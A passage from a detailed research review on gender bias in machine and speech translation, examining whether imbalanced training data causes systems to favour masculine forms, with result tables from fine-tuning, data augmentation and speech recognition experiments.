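All of these tests concern the people a text describes. Hovy and colleagues instead studied the people who write, using texts in five languages by writers of different ages and genders. After translation by Bing, DeepL or Google, the texts "sounded" older and more male than the originals.

This finding is about style and doesn't show that the translations of women's texts were less accurate. The researchers suggest that the systems reflect the mix of authors in their training data, but outsiders can't check that data.

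### The cost of correcting the output

A difference in accuracy or BLEU is a poor guide to how much trouble it causes. Savoldi and colleagues had 88 people correct Google Translate output so that it referred to a woman or to a man. Each sample had 250 sentences. Each person edited some sentences into the feminine and others into the masculine, but never the same sentence into both. The editors were professional translators, except for one group of high-school students.

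| Translation into | Gender in the source | Time, feminine (h:min) | Time, masculine (h:min) | Sentences edited, feminine | Sentences edited, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian (Wikipedia) | given | 2:58 | 2:11 | 142 | 83 |
| Italian (TED talks) | not given | 2:33 | 1:27 | 226 | 58 |
| Italian (Wikipedia) | not given | 2:38 | 0:57 | 243 | 70 |
| Spanish (Wikipedia) | not given | 2:13 | 1:13 | 242 | 93 |
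| German (Wikipedia) | not given | 2:12 | 0:30 | 228 | 40 |
| Italian (Wikipedia), students | not given | 2:08 | 0:29 | 242 | 38 |

On average, the feminine versions took about twice as long as the masculine ones and needed about three times as much editing. In five of the six rows, the source didn't specify gender, so the extra work comes mainly from the masculine default. It still affects a woman who wants her biography translated. The first row is closer to a test of accuracy, because the English identified women as women, and the feminine versions still took 36% longer.

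The students edited less than the professionals and mostly changed only the gendered words, so their figures may come closest to isolating the effect of gender. However, all the sentences contained gendered words, so the difference would be smaller in texts that rarely mention people.

The researchers also estimated what an agency might charge for the Italian work. At rates that depend on the amount of editing, 5,629 words would cost about €203 in the feminine, 14% more than the €177 for the masculine. At a flat rate per word, the customer would pay the same for both, and the translator would do the extra editing without extra pay.

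The estimated 14% difference in price depends heavily on the price list, where the rate is 35% of the full translation rate when the amount of editing is below 10 on a standard scale, and 40% between 10 and 20. The feminine versions averaged 10.9 and the masculine ones 4.6. Slightly less editing of the feminine versions would have reduced the estimated difference to zero, so the times are the more reliable finding.

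Differences in BLEU predicted this effort poorly. Across individual sentences, the correlation between the BLEU gap and the gap in time or editing was only about 0.2 in absolute value. Halving the BLEU gap would therefore not necessarily halve the extra work for women.

### From a gap to its cause

Several of these studies attribute their results to training data. Stanovsky and colleagues suggest that systems do better on men because masculine roles are more frequent in the data. Murillo and colleagues blame both the frequency of masculine forms and their role as the grammatical default. Neither group counted the forms in the training data of the systems it tested.

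These gaps could have causes other than imbalanced data. Microsoft's ΔG in 2019 was zero for German and 36.8 for Spanish. Its German training data may have been better balanced, or German may be easier because it resembles English, as Stanovsky and colleagues suggest. The programs that detect gender in the output also differ between languages and may make different errors.

The Tower models pose a similar problem. Instruction tuning cut the gap in Italian from 56 points to 21, so the skew in the original training data can't be the only thing that determines its size. But Manna and colleagues don't know which part of the tuning was responsible. The tuning data may have had more feminine examples, or training on translation tasks may have led the model to use pronouns it had previously ignored. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to train identical systems on data that differ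 only in the balance of masculine and feminine forms and compare the gaps.

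## Is the imbalance in the training data what causes the gap?

Imbalance in the training data is one cause of the gap. When Choubey and colleagues added sentences about women to the training data of five translation systems, accuracy for women rose in every language, whereas adding sentences about men lowered it slightly. But accuracy was still higher for men in four of the five languages after feminine sentences outnumbered masculine ones. Other researchers closed most of the gap with a few hundred sentences, far too few to change the balance of a corpus of millions. The number of feminine examples, and what a system can learn from each one, seem to matter more than the ratio.

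### Common words and accurate words

The simplest evidence is a correlation. Eluz and colleagues ran OpusMT, a freely available family of translation systems, on WinoMT sentences about the 40 occupations they had counted. Native speakers had supplied 67 pairs of masculine and feminine job titles in German, 54 in Hebrew and 45 in Spanish. They compared the F1 score of each form, such as *Ärztin*, with its frequency in OPUS-100 and with the number of pieces the system splits it into.

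More frequent forms had higher F1 scores in all three languages. Forms with more pieces tended to have lower scores, but this link was statistically significant only in German.

Rare words also split into more pieces, so the researchers tested whether the number of pieces still mattered once they took frequency into account. They found no sign that it did (p = 0.78 for German, 0.62 for Spanish and 0.39 for Hebrew). With so few pairs per language, the test could have missed a modest effect.

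The word frequencies are estimates, because OPUS-100 is only a sample of the collection OpusMT was trained on. If an estimate is wrong, the number of pieces can partly reflect the word's true frequency and so look more important than it is. That did not happen here, which is mildly reassuring.

Other research suggests that how words are split does make some difference. *Unmasking Biases* (Mash et al., 2024) compared several ways of splitting words for translation from English into Catalan. Two standard methods, byte-pair encoding and SentencePiece Unigram, were the most accurate on gender when the text gave context. Without context, Morfessor produced more feminine forms than the other methods, though still only a small percentage. The character-based speech systems described earlier also handled feminine forms better than systems that used byte-pair encoding on the same data.

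The correlation between frequency and accuracy also has a weakness, because it covers masculine and feminine forms together. Masculine forms are more common, so anything else that makes them easier to translate, such as shorter endings, would also make common words look more accurate.

### A balanced corpus and a masculine system

A corpus can be nearly balanced overall and still produce a system with a large gap. Saunders and Byrne, in *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, trained three systems from English and counted the training sentences with masculine and feminine words on the English side:

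| English into | Sentence pairs | Masculine per feminine sentence | ΔG on WinoMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 17.5 million | 2.4 | 18.6 |
| Spanish | 10 million | 1.1 | 36.7 |
| Hebrew | 185,000 | 1.8 | 15.1 |

The Spanish system had the most balanced data and the largest gap. On WinoMT it produced more than six masculine forms for every feminine one.

One of the three systems was trained on United Nations documents, where many of the feminine words are in phrases like "empower women" and "violence against women". These raise the feminine count without showing the system how to translate a woman's job title. This fits the idea that the balance within each occupation matters more than the balance of the whole corpus. However, the systems also differ in language, subject matter and amount of data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one factor.

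### Balanced sentences and a shifted default

Testing whether the imbalance causes the gap requires changing the data. Eluz and colleagues further trained the finished OpusMT systems on pairs of sentences like "He is the doctor" and "She is the doctor", with equal numbers of each. They updated only the embedding layer, which stores a list of numbers for each word or piece of a word. The extra training took about ten minutes on one graphics processor.

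In another version, they also added every job title to the system's vocabulary, so that it no longer had to split any of them. These are the full results from Eluz and colleagues, with accuracy and both gaps measured on WinoMT and BLEU on OPUS-100:

| System | Accuracy | ΔG | ΔS | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, original | 62.2 | 9.6 | 12.5 | 31.4 |
| German, fine-tuned | 67.1 | −2.9 | 21.5 | 31.3 |
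| German, fine-tuned, added vocabulary | 67.8 | 1.1 | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Spanish, original | 56.3 | 16.4 | 16.7 | 42.8 |
| Spanish, fine-tuned | 58.9 | 10.9 | 20.0 | 42.0 |
| Spanish, fine-tuned, added vocabulary | 58.0 | 14.0 | 18.2 | 38.3 |
| Hebrew, original | 52.1 | 12.3 | 40.4 | 36.0 |
| Hebrew, fine-tuned | 54.0 | 7.8 | 35.1 | 35.8 |
| Hebrew, fine-tuned, added vocabulary | 52.4 | 10.4 | 40.7 | 35.1 |

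Fine-tuning alone raised accuracy and lowered ΔG in all three languages, with little effect on BLEU. Adding new whole words to the vocabulary mostly made results worse. The researchers conclude that the balance of the data matters more than word splitting. The comparison may understate the effect of splitting, though, because the system presumably had to learn the new words from the fine-tuning sentences alone.

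In German, the gap between men and women almost vanished while the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical cases grew from 12.5 to over 21. Both can happen at once if fine-tuning makes every feminine form more likely, whatever the pronoun. Suppose it multiplies the odds of the feminine by four in a system that makes only weak use of pronouns (the odds are invented):

| Person in the source | Odds of the feminine, before | Odds of the feminine, after | Effect |
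|---|---|---|---|
| Woman mechanic | 1/10 | 4/10 | still masculine, wrong |
| Man mechanic | 1/15 | 4/15 | still masculine, right |
| Woman hairdresser | 1/2 | 2 | now feminine, right |
| Man hairdresser | 1/3 | 4/3 | now feminine, wrong |

Before the change, the system gets both men right and both women wrong. Afterwards it gets one man and one woman right, so the gender gap is gone. But it still makes two errors, now on the two people who don't fit the stereotype, including the woman mechanic, whom it also got wrong before.

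The real German system's accuracy did rise by about five points, so a shift in the default can't be the only change. Still, a developer who looked only at ΔG would think the problem was solved. The low ΔS of a strongly masculine system can be equally misleading. The Spanish system that Saunders and Byrne trained had a ΔS of 2.0 because it translated nearly everyone as a man, so its accuracy was about 50% whether or not people fitted the stereotype.

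The fine-tuning sentences used the same job titles as the WinoMT test, so part of the gain may come from training on those particular words.

### Adding sentences about women or about men

Choubey and colleagues ran the closest thing to a controlled experiment on text translation. They worked in five steps:

1. They trained an ordinary system on a public corpus.
2. They searched English news text for sentences with only masculine or only feminine words for people.
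3. They translated those sentences with the ordinary system.
4. They discarded any translation of a feminine sentence that contained a grammatically masculine word, and the reverse for masculine sentences.
5. They added the remaining pairs to the original corpus and trained a new system from scratch.

One system got only feminine sentences as extra data, one got the same number of masculine sentences, and one got both. Another got randomly chosen news sentences, to check whether extra data of any kind would help.

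They measured the gap with ΔR, the percentage of men a system gets right minus the percentage of women. Unlike ΔG, it isn't affected by precision. These are the results on WinoMT:

| Sentences added | ΔR, German | French | Hebrew | Italian | Russian | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 13.3 | 30.9 | 50.9 | 46.6 | 52.4 |
| Random | 13.0 | 15.0 | 31.9 | 55.9 | 45.0 | 52.7 |
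| Masculine | 22.0 | 25.0 | 34.7 | 65.0 | 50.9 | 52.8 |
| Feminine | −1.0 | 5.6 | 25.1 | 24.6 | 43.0 | 57.3 |
| Both | −0.3 | 10.2 | 31.6 | 41.3 | 47.8 | 58.8 |

The masculine and feminine rows make the best comparison. Both sets of added sentences came from the same kind of text, went through the same process and were the same size, so they differ mainly in gender. In all five languages, the gap was smaller with the feminine sentences than with the masculine ones, by 8 points (Russian) to 40 points (Italian). This is good evidence that the gender make-up of training data affects the gap.

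The published scores also give a rough accuracy for each gender, assuming that the systems got none of WinoMT's 240 neutral cases right. These are the averages over the five languages:

| Sentences added | Women right | Men right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 72% |
| Random | 40% | 72% |
| Masculine | 37% | 76% |
| Feminine | 51% | 71% |
| Both | 50% | 76% |

Feminine sentences helped women a good deal and cost men almost nothing. Adding both kinds helped both genders.

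Adding both kinds of sentence did not hurt translation quality, as BLEU on general test sets stayed within a point of the original system's in every language. An earlier version of the same paper, Choubey and colleagues' *Improving Gender Translation Accuracy with Filtered Self-Training* (2021), reports that BLEU also stayed about the same when sentences of only one gender were added.

Other tests mostly support these results. Fluent speakers checked 100 WinoMT translations per system. After both kinds of sentence were added, the share they judged to have the correct gender rose from 79% to 93% in German and from 50% to 65% in Italian, but did not improve in Russian (80% before, 79% after). Their ratings of both Russian systems were far higher than the automatic scores of 34% and 39%, so the Russian figures in the first table are not very reliable.

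On the MuST-SHE sentences whose words give a gender cue, the share of feminine words matching the reference rose from 32.5% to 41.9% in Italian and from 57.5% to 60.9% in French. These sentences come from real talks and don't resemble those in WinoMT.

The filtering step makes the added data slightly unusual, because German gives every noun a gender, including nouns for things. A correct translation of "She had her share of sorrows" failed the filter because *Anteil* ("share") is masculine. Choubey and colleagues checked a sample of 100 German translations by hand and found that the filter had discarded most of the correct ones. The sentences that passed had hardly any nouns of the other gender, so a feminine pronoun in the English appeared with feminine words throughout the German. Ordinary text about women is more mixed, so a system might learn less from it.

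#### More feminine sentences, and still a gap

When Choubey and colleagues added only feminine sentences, by their counts they reversed the imbalance in the data. The original German corpus had about 36,000 feminine sentences and 250,000 masculine ones. Adding 428,000 feminine sentences brought the ratio to nearly two feminine sentences for each masculine one. The same calculation gives roughly five to one in Russian and about four to one in Hebrew.

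If the ratio of such sentences determined which gender a system translates better, these systems should have done better for women. Only the German system did, by one point. The Hebrew system still did 25 points better for men.

One likely reason is that the added sentences don't change the rest of the corpus, including any masculine job titles in translations of English sentences without a gender cue. The Hebrew and Italian corpora are also small, with under 200,000 sentence pairs each, so those systems may already have been poor at linking pronouns to people.

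#### Retraining compared with fine-tuning

Training from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Choubey and colleagues also tried training the existing systems further on the new sentences, mixed with an equal number from the original corpus. This raised average accuracy to 55.9%, about half the gain they got from retraining from scratch. The gap nearly closed in German and French, falling to 3.5 and 4.8 points, but stayed at about 52 points in Italian, where retraining had cut it to 41.

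### A few hundred handmade sentences

Saunders and Byrne used far less data. They wrote 388 English sentences of the form "The engineer finished his work" and "The engineer finished her work", covering 194 occupations, and produced correct translations of them. They then fine-tuned their German, Spanish and Hebrew systems on these sentences.

That is about one new sentence for every 45,000 in the German corpus. Even so, accuracy on WinoMT rose from 60.1% to 78.3% in German, from 49.6% to 68.6% in Spanish and from 51.3% to 65.7% in Hebrew. The table shows ΔG and BLEU for several versions of the experiment in Saunders and Byrne:

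| System | ΔG, German | ΔG, Spanish | ΔG, Hebrew | BLEU, German | BLEU, Spanish | BLEU, Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.6 | 36.7 | 15.1 | 42.7 | 27.8 | 23.8 |
| Handmade set | −0.7 | 5.2 | −3.3 | 40.8 | 26.7 | 22.9 |
| Handmade set, no jobs shared with WinoMT | 3.9 | 9.5 | −6.2 | 40.6 | 26.5 | 23.1 |
| Handmade set, longer training | −3.2 | 0.8 | −4.2 | 36.5 | 25.3 | 22.5 |
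| Handmade set, with a penalty for change | 2.2 | 5.8 | −0.4 | 42.2 | 27.2 | 23.3 |

Fine-tuning on so few sentences can have a large effect because it comes last. During this stage the system trains only on these sentences, which contain exactly as many men as women. They therefore influence it much more than their share of all the training data would suggest.

Besides being balanced, the sentences teach the system to use pronouns. Each pair is identical except for "his" or "her", so the system can't translate both correctly from the occupation alone. A large gain from such data could mean that the original system had too strong a masculine default, or that it had never learned to rely enough on pronouns.

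#### Practice for the test

Saunders and Byrne checked whether the system had simply learned the job titles in WinoMT. They removed every occupation that appears in the test and replaced them with sentences like "The tall woman finished her work". Accuracy still rose to 71.2% in German, 64.1% in Spanish and 56.5% in Hebrew. So about 60% of the gain in German, three quarters in Spanish and just over a third in Hebrew remained without any shared occupations.

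Much of the improvement therefore comes from more than memorised vocabulary, especially in German and Spanish. But the handmade sentences, like those in WinoMT, are short and contain a job title and a pronoun, so the experiment doesn't show how much the systems would improve on ordinary text.

#### Forgetting

The handmade sentences are so repetitive that a system trained on them for too long starts to lose its general translation ability, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. With longer training, German accuracy on WinoMT reached 85.3%, but BLEU fell by more than six points.

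One remedy, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the training loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × Σ *F*ⱼ (θⱼ − θⱼ*)²

Here θⱼ is one of the network's adjustable numbers, θⱼ* is its value before fine-tuning, and *F*ⱼ estimates how much general translation depends on it. The developer sets λ, the strength of the penalty. The penalty for changing a number is larger the more general translation depends on it. With this penalty, BLEU fell by only about half a point and most of the gain in gender accuracy remained.

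Another remedy keeps the original system's translation and uses the fine-tuned system only to change the gender of the words. For "the doctor", the original system might produce *der Arzt*, and the fine-tuned system then chooses between that and *die Ärztin*. With the system that had longer training, this method gave 81.7% accuracy in German and lowered BLEU by only 0.2.

This method also works on other developers' systems. Saunders and Byrne applied it to the commercial translations that Stanovsky and colleagues had collected in 2019. Accuracy in German, which had ranged from 48.6% to 74.1%, rose to between 78.4% and 82.0%. The correction needed no information about those systems' training data. Because it works whatever the data were, its success can't show that the data caused the gap.

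#### Natural sentences instead of templates

Costa-jussà and de Jorge (2020) fine-tuned a system on a small gender-balanced set of real sentences from Wikipedia. According to the survey *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), they mixed in some general text to limit forgetting. Natural sentences mention people in more varied ways than a template does, so a system has less opportunity to learn one fixed pattern. They are also harder to control, because sentences about women may differ from sentences about men in topic and difficulty, whereas the handmade pairs differ in one word.

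### Swapping "he" and "she"

Another way to balance a corpus is counterfactual data augmentation, which adds a copy of each sentence about a man or a woman with the gender swapped. This is fairly easy in English, because a list of word swaps such as "he" for "she" and "man" for "woman" covers most cases.

Swapping genders in translation data also requires changing the other sentence in each pair. Making a doctor female in a German sentence means changing the noun, its article, and any adjectives and later pronouns that refer to her, while leaving the words for other people and objects unchanged. Saunders and Byrne note that an earlier method for languages with grammatical gender handles words in isolation and is hard to apply to sentences with several linked words.

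They used a shortcut. They swapped the genders in the English and had their original system translate the result. Then they fine-tuned that system on four versions of the data. ΔG on WinoMT came out as follows:

| Fine-tuned on | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.6 | 36.7 | 15.1 |
| Gendered sentences from the corpus, original translations | 15.9 | 24.3 | 12.2 |
| The same sentences, system's own translations | 20.0 | 31.6 | 23.0 |
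| Swapped sentences, system's own translations | 15.4 | 24.5 | 20.7 |
| Original and swapped sentences together | 12.6 | 26.2 | 20.8 |

The combined set had equal numbers of masculine and feminine words in English, but it did much less to narrow the gap than the 388 handmade sentences. In Hebrew it widened the gap. In Spanish it did slightly worse than ordinary corpus sentences with no swapping.

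The translations are probably the reason. A system with a masculine default will often translate a swapped sentence about a woman as if she were a man, and fine-tuning on that output trains it to ignore "she". Using the system's own translations raised ΔG by 4 to 11 points compared with the original translations of the same sentences. Choubey and colleagues also trained on machine translations, but they discarded those that lost the gender.

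The third and fourth rows isolate the effect of the swap, since the same system translated both sets. Swapping lowered ΔG in all three languages, by 2 to 7 points. The largest drop was in Spanish, where the corpus was already nearly balanced, so swapping barely changed the overall ratio. The swap may have mattered there because it changed officials and experts from "he" to "she", which gave the system sentences about women with job titles instead of sentences that mention women in phrases about violence and empowerment.

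### An artificial language with a controlled ratio

The cleanest way to study the gender ratio is with artificial data. In *Using Artificial French Data to Understand the Emergence of Gender Bias*, Conti and Wisniewski (2023) wrote a small grammar that generates random sentences from French words. The sentences make no sense, so they contain no stereotypes. They trained small language models on sets of 10,000 sentences, varying the share of feminine noun phrases from 50% down to 10% and training twenty models for each share.

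They wanted to know which gender a model assigns when it has nothing to go on. For this they used nouns that had only ever appeared with words like *chaque* ("each"), which has one form for both genders. A simple classifier then guessed each noun's gender from the model's internal representation of it. They scored the models with

bias = 2 × (share of nouns guessed as the majority gender) − 1

A score of 0 means an even split, 1 means the classifier always predicted the majority gender, and −1 means it always predicted the minority one.

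The scores varied widely among models trained on the same gender ratio. Some models leaned strongly toward one gender even after training on perfectly balanced data. Cutting the feminine share of the data from 50% to 10% made no substantial difference. Conti and Wisniewski conclude that balancing the data may not be enough to prevent gender bias.

A separate experiment set individual gender ratios for some nouns that can refer to a man or a woman, such as *artiste*. When a noun had been feminine in 75% of its gendered appearances, the classifier guessed feminine about 61% of the time in ambiguous sentences. So the models picked up the ratios for individual words, but only partly. When the sentence had a gendered article, the classifier was right nearly every time, even for nouns that usually had the other gender.

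Accuracy also depended little on how common a noun was. In ambiguous sentences, it was 77.3% for the most common quarter of nouns and 73.9% for the rarest. When the sentence had a gendered article or adjective, accuracy was about 98% for both groups.

This challenges the idea that a skewed corpus automatically produces a skewed default, but it only partly applies to translation. A translation system has to output *il* or *la*, and training directly rewards it for choosing the more common one. The artificial models never had to choose a gender for the nouns in the main experiment, because those nouns appeared only with words that don't show gender. The score also measures what a classifier could detect inside the model, which may differ from the model's output.

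The cues were also much easier. A French article is close to its noun, while an English pronoun may come ten words after the job title and could refer to someone else. The models were tiny, and Conti and Wisniewski say their results may not hold for large models trained on real text.

The experiment with *artiste* is closer to translation, since "doctor" and "nurse" also have existing gender associations. Its result agrees with the Spanish case above, where the system preferred masculine job titles even though the corpus as a whole was balanced.

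### The ratio, the number of examples and the cue

Adding feminine sentences lowers the ratio of masculine to feminine examples, but it also increases the number of feminine examples and gives the system more training in connecting a word like "she" to a feminine form. Only the change in ratio tests imbalance in the strict sense. The results from Choubey and colleagues let us partly separate these three effects.

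Two comparisons in their data keep the number of feminine sentences fixed and change only the number of masculine ones. These are the approximate figures for women in German, using the same assumption as before:

| Sentences added | Feminine sentences in the corpus | Masculine sentences in the corpus | Women right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36,000 | 250,000 | 71% |
| Masculine | 36,000 | 678,000 | 69% |
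| Feminine | 464,000 | 250,000 | 90% |
| Both | 464,000 | 678,000 | 91% |

Increasing the number of feminine sentences about thirteenfold raised accuracy for women by around 20 points. Nearly tripling the number of masculine sentences hardly affected it, whether feminine sentences were scarce or plentiful. In German, the shortage of feminine examples therefore seems to have done much more harm than the surplus of masculine ones.

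The ratio had more effect elsewhere. Adding masculine sentences to the original corpus lowered accuracy for women from about 64% to 57% in French and from 16% to 10% in Italian. In Italian, accuracy for women was also lower with both kinds of sentence added (33%) than with feminine ones alone (39%). These figures appear to come from one training run per system, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

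The German scores also suggest that the system learned to use the cue better but kept its masculine default. With both kinds of sentence added, it was about equally accurate for men and women, with a ΔR of −0.3. Its ΔG should also have been close to zero, but it was −4.4. Choubey and colleagues point out that using masculine forms for people whom the source calls "they" lowers ΔG. A calculation from the published scores implies that the system still did this for most of the 240 neutral cases.

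That is what one would expect, because the new sentences all had a clear gender cue and so didn't train the system to handle sentences without one differently. This kind of training helps when the text calls a woman "she", but a woman who types "I am a doctor" may still get a masculine translation.

Saunders and Byrne's handmade sentences have the same limitation, since every one contains "his", "her", "man" or "woman". To change the default, developers would probably need training pairs in which the English gives no gender cue and the translation is feminine as often as masculine. Testing a system before and after on sentences without a cue, as Manna and colleagues do with "they", would show whether such data had worked. Minimal pair accuracy would separately show whether the system had become better at using pronouns.

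## Does the gender balance of recorded voices matter in speech translation?

When a woman says "I am a doctor", her voice usually gives a cue to her gender that the written words would not, and a system that translates directly from audio has access to that cue. Whether the system uses it seems to depend less on how many of the recorded speakers are women than on the translations paired with their recordings. *Addressing Speaker Gender Bias in Large Scale Speech Translation Systems* (Bansal, Joshi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes a system trained on about 90 million recordings, roughly a third of them by women. When women talked about themselves in English, the system chose the right gender for only 10% of the gendered Spanish words. Most of the translations used in training were masculine, whoever was speaking.

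### Voices and forms

Speech data can be unbalanced because men do most of the talking or because the translations contain mostly masculine forms. MuST-C, the collection of TED talks used in many of these experiments, has both problems. In its Italian portion, Gaido and colleagues counted 1,569 talks by men and 725 by women, with 316 hours of men's speech and 136 of women's.

The two imbalances could do different kinds of harm. A system trained on few women's voices may misrecognise what women say and so mistranslate any word, even one like "bridge" that has nothing to do with gender. If the training data contains mostly masculine forms, the system may recognise every word a woman says and still translate "I was born" as the masculine *sono nato*.

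Counting voices and forms separately also doesn't show whether they match. If half of the recordings are by women, but a text translation system translated all the transcripts and always chose the masculine, the data contain no example of a woman's voice paired with *sono nata*. A system would learn more about when to use the feminine from a corpus with only 30% women and correct translations.

### Changing the share of women in speech recognition

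Most experiments on voices test speech recognition, in which a system transcribes speech in the same language. These experiments can show whether a system recognises women's words less well than men's. They can't show which gender it would use for a woman speaker in translation, because an English recogniser never has to choose between the masculine *nato* and the feminine *nata*.

Speech recognition is usually measured by its word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words per 100 words in the correct transcript. Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier (2019), in *Gender Representation in French Broadcast Corpora and Its Impact on ASR Performance*, studied a recogniser for French radio and television. A literature review, *Hey ASR System! Why Aren't You More Inclusive?* (2022), reports that women in this study made up 33.6% of the speakers and 22.6% of the speaking time, and that the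 error rate was 42.9% for women and 34.3% for men. But the men and women also had different roles, and few of the women were anchors. The recogniser could do well on speakers with media experience, regardless of gender, if the data contained enough of their speech.

The same group later varied the share of women in the training data directly. In *Investigating the Impact of Gender Representation in ASR Training Data*, Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier (2021) used LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook recordings. They built training sets of 3,816 recordings, with 30%, 50% or 70% read by women, and smaller sets of 2,671 recordings read only by men or only by women. They also built two other sets with 50% women, using different selections of speakers.

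| Share of women in training | Error rate, women | Error rate, men |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.7% | 9.1% |
| 30% | 10.9% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 11.0% | 9.1% |
| 50%, second selection | 10.2% | 8.1% |
| 50%, third selection | 8.3% | 6.8% |
| 70% | 9.6% | 8.3% |
| 100% | 10.9% | 12.7% |

Removing all women's voices from the training data clearly raised women's error rate. When women's share rose from 30% to 70%, the gap between men and women narrowed from 2.6 points to 1.3, and men's error rate was the same at both shares. But men had lower error rates than women with all three balanced sets. The choice of speakers also mattered at least as much as the ratio, since women's error rate ranged from 8.3% to 11.0% among the balanced sets. Garnerin and colleagues suggest that error rates depend on how closely the training voices resemble the test voices, which the labels "man" and "woman" capture only roughly.

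ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology*, worked with the same audiobooks but started from a finished recogniser, the small version of OpenAI's Whisper. They trained it further on eleven sets of equal size, raising the share of women from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. These are some of the results:

| Share of women in further training | Error rate, women | Error rate, men |
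|---|---|---|
| Original Whisper | 11.7% | 9.1% |
| 0% | 8.5% | 8.4% |
| 50% | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| 60% | 9.1% | 9.2% |
| 70% | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| 80% | 9.6% | 10.2% |
| 100% | 7.6% | 9.5% |

Women's error rate fell by the same amount whether half the new recordings were of women or all were of men. Whisper had already been trained on women's voices, so the new recordings may mainly have adapted it to audiobooks. ElGhazaly and colleagues recommend 60% to 70% women as the best compromise between accuracy and fairness, but their results don't support so precise a range. Overall error was lowest at 70% women and nearly at its highest at 80%, which looks more like chance than a real effect of raising women's share by ten percentage points. They report only one training run for each share, and the test has only 33 speakers.

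A little speech from the less common gender may be enough to make up for an imbalance. *Don't speak too fast* (2021) examines models that learn from raw recordings before developers adapt them to particular tasks. Balanced recordings generally gave the best results, but an imbalance did not always do much damage, and adding a small amount of speech from the other gender could make a model perform as well as the balanced one or better. Skewed recordings quickly made models worse at identifying speakers but hardly affected how well they recognised emotions.

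### Gaps that favour women

In *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles*, Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2024) tested Whisper and Meta's SeamlessM4T on speech recognition in 19 languages and found gender gaps in both directions. Both models did better for women on average in two of the three datasets. The direction also varied by language, and sometimes between the two models on the same recordings. These results are not what we would expect if men's larger share of recordings determined which gender large models recognise better.

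An average can hide the effect on users. In one Arabic dataset, Whisper got more than one word in five wrong in 50% of men's recordings and 40% of women's. In Dutch, the two shares were about equal. The researchers measured pitch, loudness, speaking rate and vocabulary, but none of these consistently explained the gaps. They could not test whether the gender balance of the training voices did, because neither company had published it.

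They also compared men with people who identify as neither men nor women, in five languages. SeamlessM4T made 53% more errors for the second group than for men in Catalan, and 39% more in English. These estimates are unreliable because the samples were tiny, with only eight recordings from the second group in Catalan, so more data is needed.

### Balanced voices in speech translation

Experiments on translation itself are much rarer, and they also found little effect. In 2022, researchers pre-trained versions of wav2vec 2.0, a model that learns from raw speech, on either gender-balanced or single-gender voices, then used them in recognition and translation systems. Single-gender pre-training lowered overall accuracy when they trained the whole model further for recognition. When they used the pre-trained model only to prepare the audio for another system, the balanced version did not always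 perform better in recognition or translation. In both cases, the relative difference in performance between the female and male test sets changed little.

Gaido and colleagues compared balanced and unbalanced data in the last stage of training their system that receives a tag with the speaker's gender. One version used all the women's talks and an equal amount of men's. The other used all the data, about 70% of it from men. With the extra men's speech, accuracy on feminine forms rose from 68.8% to 69.8% in Italian but fell from 68.6% to 65.8% in French. Accuracy on masculine forms rose by three to five points.

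The system trained on the same ratio of men's to women's recordings in both versions, so this result doesn't show that the ratio is unimportant. With the full data, the researchers repeated women's recordings so that each small batch of training examples had equal numbers from men and women. The experiment therefore tested the effect of adding male speakers without giving female ones less weight. The result is consistent with the German text experiment by Choubey and colleagues, in which extra masculine sentences did little harm to results for women.

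### Forms that go against the training data

The second imbalance is in the words of the translations. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* has the most detailed evidence, from the Transformer and Conformer described earlier, both trained only on MuST-C. For words about the speaker, such as *diventato* and *diventata* ("become"), the masculine form made up about 70% of the training occurrences, averaged over terms so that a rare word counts as much as a common one.

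The Transformer, the more accurate of the two designs, got about four in five feminine words right. If it had simply copied the more common form of each term, nearly all of its output would have been masculine. The researchers checked each word it produced against the training counts:

| Transformer output | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine words | 197 | 152 | 152 |
| of which the rarer form in training | 88% | 86% | 92% |
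| Masculine words | 243 | 203 | 205 |
| of which the more common form in training | 91% | 92% | 94% |

They correctly conclude that the model doesn't reproduce the gender associations of individual terms, but the percentages are weaker evidence about the influence of the training data than they seem. The masculine was the more common form for about nine in ten of the words in this test, so a system that identified every speaker's gender perfectly would also use the rarer form for about nine in ten of its feminine words. Any system that makes good use of the voice should therefore have high figures in the second row.

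A better check is to ask whether the system writes the feminine more often when that form is the more common one. The published counts allow this, with the three languages added together:

| More common form in training | Transformer: feminine output | Conformer: feminine output |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine | 42% (443 of 1,043) | 34% (352 of 1,028) |
| Feminine | 53% (58 of 109) | 48% (54 of 113) |

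Copying would give 0% in the first row and 100% in the second. The actual difference between the rows is 11 points for the Transformer and 14 for the Conformer, so a term's frequency may have had some influence, but far less than copying would produce. This estimate is uncertain because the second row has few words, many of them from the same talks, and the two rows may differ in how many of the speakers were women.

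None of this rules out a general effect of the skew. A system could learn that masculine forms are usually right and apply that to all words, including those for which the feminine is more common. The researchers interpret their results this way, writing that the masculine skew "clearly influences model behavior" through a broad preference rather than memorised terms. The accuracy gap fits that account, since both designs made far more mistakes on feminine words. But both trained on the same skewed talks, with no system trained on balanced forms for comparison, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap the skew caused. Text translation may also differ, as Iluz and colleagues found that systems were more accurate on job titles more common in the training data.

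#### What happens without the audio

The test with the audio blanked out, described earlier, isolates this broad preference. The researchers also compared its results word by word with the complete system's choices.

In the Italian training data, the masculine *diventato* accounted for 57% of the occurrences of "become". Without the audio, the Transformer gave *diventato* a probability of 85% against the feminine *diventata*. With a woman's voice as input, it gave *diventata* 99%. For 70% to 78% of the feminine words the complete Transformer produced, the version without audio gave the masculine form a higher probability.

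Without audio, the Conformer had a weaker masculine preference than the Transformer, but its preferences with and without audio were more strongly correlated (0.62 to 0.65, compared with 0.38 to 0.47).

#### The word "I"

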